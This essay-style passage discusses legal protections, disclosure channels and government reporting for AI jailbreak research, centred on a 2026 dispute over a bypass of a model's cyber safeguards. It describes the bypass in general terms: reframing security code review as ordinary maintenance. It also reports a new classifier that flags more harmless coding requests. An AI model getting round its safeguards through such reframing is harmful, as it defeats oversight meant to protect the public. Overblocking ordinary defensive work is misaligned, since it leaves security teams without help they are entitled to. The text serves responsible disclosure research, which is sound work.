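In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. It's also unclear what counts as security research. The term obviously covers testing whether an outsider can steal a user's emails through an assistant, but it may not cover testing whether a model will explain how to make a poison.

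US copyright law also poses a risk, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The government grants exemptions every three years and has one for security research, but in 2024 it refused to add one for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI. The Copyright Office thought the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. This suggests that Section 1201 may be a smaller obstacle than the terms of service, but a company could still invoke it.

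The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for researchers acting in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on one for people who find and report flaws. Until one is in force, British researchers need to rely on the system owner's permission. A defence written for people who probe networks might not cover people who test what a model will say.

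Developers can remove part of the risk with a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research within the policy's scope, but that scope excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of models. The policy also welcomes jailbreak reports by email, though the promise does not cover the testing that produced them. Anthropic may have no intention of suing these researchers, but a university's lawyers will want an explicit commitment.

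In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer a legal safe harbor, which would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect researchers' accounts. Developers could protect accounts by, for example, letting universities or other trusted organisations vet researchers, or by giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. The technical safe harbor would probably help the doctoral student in the analyst-team study more, because automated monitoring can close her account before anyone considers her motives.

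HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor of January 2026 standardises much of this. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, an organisation that adopts the framework agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support a researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

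The framework applies only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If the student tests four companies' models and only one company has adopted it, the framework doesn't protect her from the other three. A company's promise can't bind a prosecutor either, although its authorisation of the testing makes it much harder to argue that the access was unauthorised. The lab should have found out which companies offer such protection before the student tried the wording on their models, because a safe harbor that requires researchers to follow its rules may not cover a test run before anyone had read them.

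### What developers owe, and a shared route

Usually only the developer can repair its model, so it should at least make flaws easy to report. It should provide a monitored address, let people describe the method as well as the model's answer, and have a person tell them whether the company accepts the finding. Anthropic already promises to acknowledge ordinary security reports within three business days. Developers can acknowledge jailbreak reports just as quickly, even if assessing them may take longer.

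It is less clear that developers owe researchers payment. Researchers often report software flaws without pay, and Anthropic's unpaid cyber channel has better publication terms than either paid biology bounty. But unpaid channels favour people with salaries. A bounty gives an independent researcher a reason to spend weeks on a difficult model, and makes it a little less tempting to sell what she finds. Researchers can sometimes get paid elsewhere. 0DIN, the bounty that scores reports partly by the number of vendors affected, lists models from Google and Meta. Before submitting there, a researcher should ask whether the developer will receive the report, because otherwise the flaw may go unfixed.

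Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a remedy in two stages. Developers could start on the first stage immediately:

- NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
- Each developer would publish the rubric it uses to grade severity, ideally with appeals to an independent expert. A developer that overruled the expert would need approval from its leadership and would have to count the case in published statistics.
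- Channels would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.
- Developers would regularly exchange data on jailbreaks and repairs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already belong to an information-sharing agreement brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, and the public would learn how much they use it.

In the second stage, an independent clearinghouse would accept reports from vetted researchers, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. After a limited embargo, it would pay the researcher a bounty from developers' contributions, help the researcher publish, and report how often each model fails and how long repairs take.

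The first stage would fix most of the problems with the NDAs and do developers little harm beyond embarrassment. It wouldn't help much with a company that doesn't answer reports, because a company has to want reports before it will improve how it handles them. The clearinghouse could help there, because a report is harder to ignore than a stranger's email when it comes from a body that has already checked the finding and told the company's competitors and a government.

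A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for every developer's models, which would make it an attractive target for theft. It could reduce this risk by deleting prompts once the flaw is fixed and never storing the harmful answers, but it would then have less evidence if a developer disputed the grade. Funding from developers could also influence the grades. A fixed contribution would be safer than a fee for each accepted report, because developers would not save money when a report was rejected.

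In a related proposal in 2025, Longpre and a larger group of colleagues called for standard forms for reporting AI flaws, rules of conduct for researchers, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone it concerns. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released in July 2026, supplies some of that infrastructure and passes reports to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it a first step towards their clearinghouse, but the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part. It can deliver a report to a company that has no form of its own, but the company can still ignore the report.

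A coordinator is still a good option for the analyst-team lab. Following four developers' separate rules is a lot of work for a group of psychologists, and a coordinator may know whom to contact. The lab should also write to each company directly on the first day, since waiting for a coordinator to accept the case would delay the warning. It should decline any NDA that covers its results about people, because it committed to publishing those results before it found a bypass.

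### When nobody answers

When a reporting channel fails, some researchers think they may publish everything. They reason that the company is responsible for what follows because they did their part and it didn't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn developers to expect this. To show what can happen when a vendor makes excessive legal threats or breaks its promises, they cite an independent researcher who recently made six Microsoft vulnerabilities public.

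The argument correctly faults the company, but publishing the jailbreak would punish the wrong people. If an attacker used it against a hospital, the harm would fall on patients, who had no part in ignoring the researcher's report. The researcher has a duty not to endanger them whether or not the company replies. But a company that ignores the report loses any claim to the researcher's silence about how it behaved.

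So the researcher may publish that she reported a serious flaw and got no answer. She can give the date, the model, the general kind of harm and the steps she took to reach somebody. Customers learn something useful about the company, which comes under pressure, and attackers gain little they can use. There is still a slight risk, because the disclosure suggests that the model has an unfixed flaw and an inattentive owner. This adds little if public tests have already shown the model to be weak, but if it is well defended, the researcher might name the company and not the model.

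Barton-Cooper's own conduct is a good example. Ten months after his report, he and Gleave named the company and described its response, the kind of weapon involved and the general nature of the answers, but they didn't print the jailbreak. Readers have to take his word that the answers were as bad as he claims, but they can judge SpaceXAI's reporting process without seeing instructions for a chemical weapon.

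Publishing the method needs a separate justification, which a failed reporting channel sometimes provides. If a company ignores a private report, publication has more defensive value, because it may be the only way to get a repair. Suppose this doubles V, the defensive value in the earlier inequality, from 5 to 10. For a severe jailbreak that attackers probably don't have, the risk was 18, so the researcher should still withhold the method. For a mild one that would do a tenth of the harm, the risk is 1.8, so she could have published even before the company ignored her. The company's silence changes the decision only when the risk is between 5 and 10. Even then, she should count only the value that the method adds to an announcement of the company's silence, since the announcement may already produce most of the pressure for a repair.

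A researcher should make a fair attempt to reach the company before she concludes that a reporting channel has failed. She should send enough detail to reproduce the jailbreak, state what she intends to publish and when, and try a second route, such as the company's security team or a coordinator. Two weeks of silence after an automated reply may mean only that someone is on holiday. But if the company answers that it has tested the jailbreak and considers it trivial, she has reached someone, and their dispute is about severity. She can then ask an independent expert to review the evidence, and publish an account of the disagreement that leaves out the prompt.

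If a researcher signs an NDA and the company then leaves a dangerous flaw open, she can't simply disregard her promise, and she may be sued if she breaks it. She should press the company for consent to disclose the flaw and get legal advice about whom else she can tell. She should try to prevent this problem before signing by asking for an end date for the confidentiality and the freedom to warn governments and other developers. If the company refuses both, she can decline to sign, report the jailbreak without payment, and keep her right to speak.

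## Telling a government: the Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

A researcher who gets no answer from a developer may consider going to a government, which can warn other companies and is harder to ignore. But officials may respond in ways the researcher neither wanted nor expected. In June 2026, a report about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led to a US government order that made the model unavailable to everyone for nearly three weeks.

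### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to vetted organisations for defensive security work. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and match press reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
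| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells officials that his researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Accounts differ on how the findings reached officials. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon who said that Jassy mentioned the bypass during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. But a source in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. If so, Amazon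 had less choice about whether to tell officials. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, so Amazon's report may not have been the only reason for the order.

It is unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic first. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", but they give no source or date. Amazon said that it does not discuss its conversations with governments, and Anthropic doesn't say in its account when it learned of the findings. Anthropic had seen the report by the evening of 12 June, because it described its review in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Even if Amazon notified Anthropic first, Anthropic had at most two days to respond before Jassy spoke to Bessent.

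The order required Anthropic to get a licence before it let anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access inside the country can count as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Willison's script, which queried Fable 5 every minute, stopped working at 9:59 pm Eastern time, less than five hours after the order arrived.

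### How serious was the bypass?

The government gave a broader reason than the bypass. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". The government has not published that assessment.

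The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had often clashed with the company, wrote that officials asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused a fix (*They screwed us*, 2026). Another source said officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat, but an official described hours of earlier talks. Most of these accounts come from unnamed people who each had a side to defend.

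Anthropic's technical argument is easier to assess. Anthropic says that Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It tested weaker models and reports that several, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. All eight models that it lists for the exploit demonstration succeeded, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the demonstrated results gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from existing tools.

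Anthropic had a great deal to lose, since it had just filed to go public, but outsiders with access to those models and Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty specialist, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the company was not paying her. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, her post for her company, Luta Security, explains that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the task as ordinary maintenance. Turning its output into scripts for testing the repairs then took several manual steps.

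Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. She is well qualified to judge, having helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, and she serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her, and her company sells help with managing vulnerabilities, so she has a professional interest in keeping such tools available. It would have been better if Anthropic and the government had chosen a reader together. Officials distrusted at least one expert Anthropic enlisted, whom they regarded as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios.

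Many other security professionals agreed with her. A group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, sent Lutnick and the national cyber director an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by the evening of 14 June. According to SC Media, a security trade publication, the signatories argued that models like Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Stamos added that Fable 5, unlike Mythos, couldn't turn a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack. He also said that it couldn't find every security flaw in the Linux kernel if given the whole kernel, and that Amazon had not claimed it could.

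The letter is good evidence of what defenders thought they were losing. It is weaker evidence about what was in Amazon's report, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it, and the forty signatories couldn't confirm its contents from their knowledge of security alone.

The comparison with weaker models is also limited, because a test that Haiku 4.5 can pass is too easy to show what a much stronger model could do. Amazon's examples therefore neither show that the bypass unlocked anything dangerous nor rule it out. To rule it out, testers would have to use the same method on tasks that only Mythos can do. Anthropic says that the method exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe any such test.

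On the public evidence, the bypass was probably minor. The best reason to doubt this is that officials may have had evidence they haven't released. Semafor reported, in a story Nolan summarises, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the method. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

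### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report and says that it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover other techniques. An attacker can keep trying, although Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attack.

Anthropic also writes that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". But an official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged the company's first changes inadequate and prompted further ones (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap. Neither agency's assessment is public, so readers have only the accounts of Anthropic and an unnamed official.

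The fix makes Fable 5 flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no rate. To use invented figures, if a security team makes 1,000 harmless requests a week and the share that the classifier flags rises from 2% to 5%, the team would face 30 more interruptions a week. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for the less restricted Mythos.

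When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that caused the dispute. If so, the classifier prevents little harm in such cases, and its main benefit was to restore access to the model. If the bypass would have unlocked more capability on harder tasks, the classifier is more useful, but then Anthropic's reassurances were too strong.

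After the handover, analysts are working with two assistants of different ability. An analyst may have learned from months of good results how far to trust Fable 5, but she can infer less from that experience about its substitute. The switch is also most likely on requests that look like attacks, which may be the ones she most needs help with. If an assistant like this ranked alerts automatically, the weaker model might judge the alerts that contain an intruder's code, and perhaps nobody would read the notice. A security team should record every handover and check more of the weaker model's work. It should also practise working without the assistant, since many teams lost theirs within an evening on 12 June.

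Analysts who get too many refusals may start rewording their requests, like the hospital officer with the malicious program, which would make their behaviour harder to distinguish from an attacker's. A manager can reduce the temptation by giving analysts a quick way to report a mistaken block and a second tool for urgent work.

Researchers who study such teams should record the model and the date of every session. An experiment with Fable 5 that ran from early June to late July would have used it under two sets of safeguards, with a gap of almost three weeks between them. If analysts came to trust the assistant less over that time, the experimenters couldn't easily tell whether its mistakes or its refusals were the cause.

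### When to tell officials, and what to send

Researchers should report a finding to public authorities if it could seriously harm people and officials can do something useful that the developer can't or won't do. Officials might, for example, warn hospitals about attacks already under way or reach several developers at once. Researchers should normally tell the developer first, or at the same time, because it can usually start fixing the problem soonest. They can reasonably go to officials first if the developer is likely to hide the problem or if a delay of minutes could cause harm.

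By this standard, Amazon had a weak case for volunteering its finding to a cabinet secretary within two days of the release. Anthropic was easy to reach, and no public evidence suggests that Amazon thought an attack was under way. If officials had asked for Amazon's opinion, it should have answered honestly, but it could also have told Anthropic the same day.

The recipient matters too. A technical body such as CAISI can run the bypass before it recommends anything, whereas a senior politician has to rely on other people's summaries. The word "jailbreak" could suggest anything from a narrow bypass to the loss of every safeguard, so whoever sends a report should include:

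- what the model did, and what people had to do themselves;
- which version they tested, how many attempts they made and how many failed;
- how widely available tools perform on the same task;
- what they did not test, such as other kinds of harmful request;
- when they told the developer, and how it responded;
- any commercial or personal tie to the developer or its competitors;
- what they would like officials to do.

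The exact prompts should go only to the people who will test them.

Four members of Congress from both parties later asked the Commerce Department for much of this information. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested those models by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. It would have been better to settle those questions before the order.

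A comparison with other tools would have helped most here. By Moussouris's account, Amazon's researchers gave their tasks to three Anthropic models, Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy did tell Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model. That was useful context, but an official can't judge from a general worry whether one particular bypass makes matters worse.

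A reporter should therefore include a comparison whenever it is quick and permitted. But lacking one shouldn't stop a reporter from warning the government, because a small lab may not have access to other models, and testing them may break their terms of service. A reporter who hasn't made a comparison should say so and ask the government's testers to make one.

Amazon's commercial tie to Anthropic doesn't make its finding false. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. An investor has a reason to keep quiet about a company's flaws, so Amazon is less likely to have exaggerated this one. But Amazon also sells cloud services to governments, so it had a reason to appear helpful. Officials should know about both interests, but it would be more useful to have someone with neither interest repeat the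 test.

Amazon's position also gave its warning unusual weight. Jassy could reach the Treasury Secretary in a day, whereas a doctoral student with the same evidence might wait weeks for a reply from a junior official. People with such access should be more careful about what they say, because officials are more likely to act on it before anyone has checked it.

### Acting before the severity is settled

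Officials sometimes have to act before anyone knows how bad a jailbreak is. An attacker may need only hours to use it, while experts may take weeks to agree on its severity. The developer knows its model best but has a strong interest in calling the problem minor. Officials may also have intelligence they can't share. Cutting off access to a model is also reversible, unlike an attack on a power grid.

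An example with invented numbers shows why this argument is persuasive. Suppose a severe jailbreak would do 1,000 units of harm if it remained usable for three weeks, and suspending the model for that time would do 20 units of harm through lost work, including defensive work. If suspension would prevent all of the jailbreak's harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the jailbreak is severe exceeds 2%, so an official who thinks the jailbreak is 95% likely to be harmless should still suspend the model.

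The same calculation also supports suspending the model for only three days, which would mean a loss of only about 3 units and give testers time to try the method on other models. If they found that weaker models did equally well, the estimated chance of severe harm might fall below 2%, and the suspension could end. Without such a test, a 2% threshold would justify suspending almost any powerful model, since all of them have jailbreaks. Anthropic similarly objected that the government's standard would halt new releases across the industry.

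In a statement to CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner accepted that restrictions on exporting advanced models may sometimes be justified, but wanted them to follow a transparent, risk-based process with consistent standards (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). An emergency order could follow such a process if it expired after a few days unless officials renewed it, and if officials had to show the developer their evidence, in confidence where necessary.

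The June order had no such limits in practice. It lasted 18 days and also took Mythos 5 from the vetted defenders who were using it. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, later told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether giving someone access to a hosted model counts as an export. On the public evidence, the order was an overreaction, though a brief suspension while officials had the bypass tested might have been defensible.

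Amazon isn't responsible for that decision merely because its report came first. Officials chose the remedy, and they could have asked for a comparison before imposing it. But anyone who reports to a government is responsible for misleading officials, for leaving out facts that would obviously change their minds, and for harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

How much Jassy could have foreseen is debatable. The government had never explicitly restricted the release of a leading AI model, so he could hardly have predicted it would do so within a day. Herrera and Nolan think he almost certainly knew the administration and Anthropic were on bad terms, which was a reason to be especially precise. The researchers who found the bypass bear even less responsibility, unless they exaggerated the finding or helped decide where to send it.

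A reporter who sees officials misread a finding should correct them, publicly if a private correction fails. Anthropic says that Amazon later helped it and the government review the evidence, which fulfilled part of that duty. But we shouldn't blame reporters for every excessive response. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. Researchers might also become more reluctant to report.

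### Gold Eagle and the analyst-team lab

The dispute led to the severity scales for cyber jailbreaks and to Anthropic's reporting channel for Fable 5. The government was already planning its own clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, a week before the release. The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, launched on 14 July. According to the White House (2026), it will use advanced AI to reduce duplicated scanning for flaws and tell defenders which threats and repairs to prioritize. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses Gold Eagle. The White House said at the launch that the clearinghouse was already receiving information about vulnerabilities.

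Gold Eagle differs from the independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. The law firm Steptoe describes Gold Eagle's tasks as coordinating the search for software vulnerabilities, confirming them, and helping to distribute patches. Jailbreaks don't fit easily into a process built around patches. Gold Eagle may eventually handle them, since Anthropic has promised to take part as one of its commitments on sharing information about jailbreaks and misuse. For now, a researcher who sends a jailbreak there can't be sure it will reach someone who can assess it.

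The analyst-team lab can contact the developers directly, and CERT/CC can help if some of them don't reply, so the lab doesn't need to start with a government. It should contact a technical agency such as CAISI, or its equivalent in another country, if intruders begin using the wording against hospitals or if a developer whose assistant protects hospitals ignores repeated warnings.

The lab's report should explain that the wording makes an assistant rank an alert too low, that it has not been shown to do anything else, and that intruders have other ways to hide. Above all, the lab should ask for something specific, such as a notice telling hospitals to check a sample of low-ranked alerts. If officials instead ordered the assistants offline, analysts would have to sort hundreds of alerts by hand, and an intruder might be just as likely to go unnoticed.
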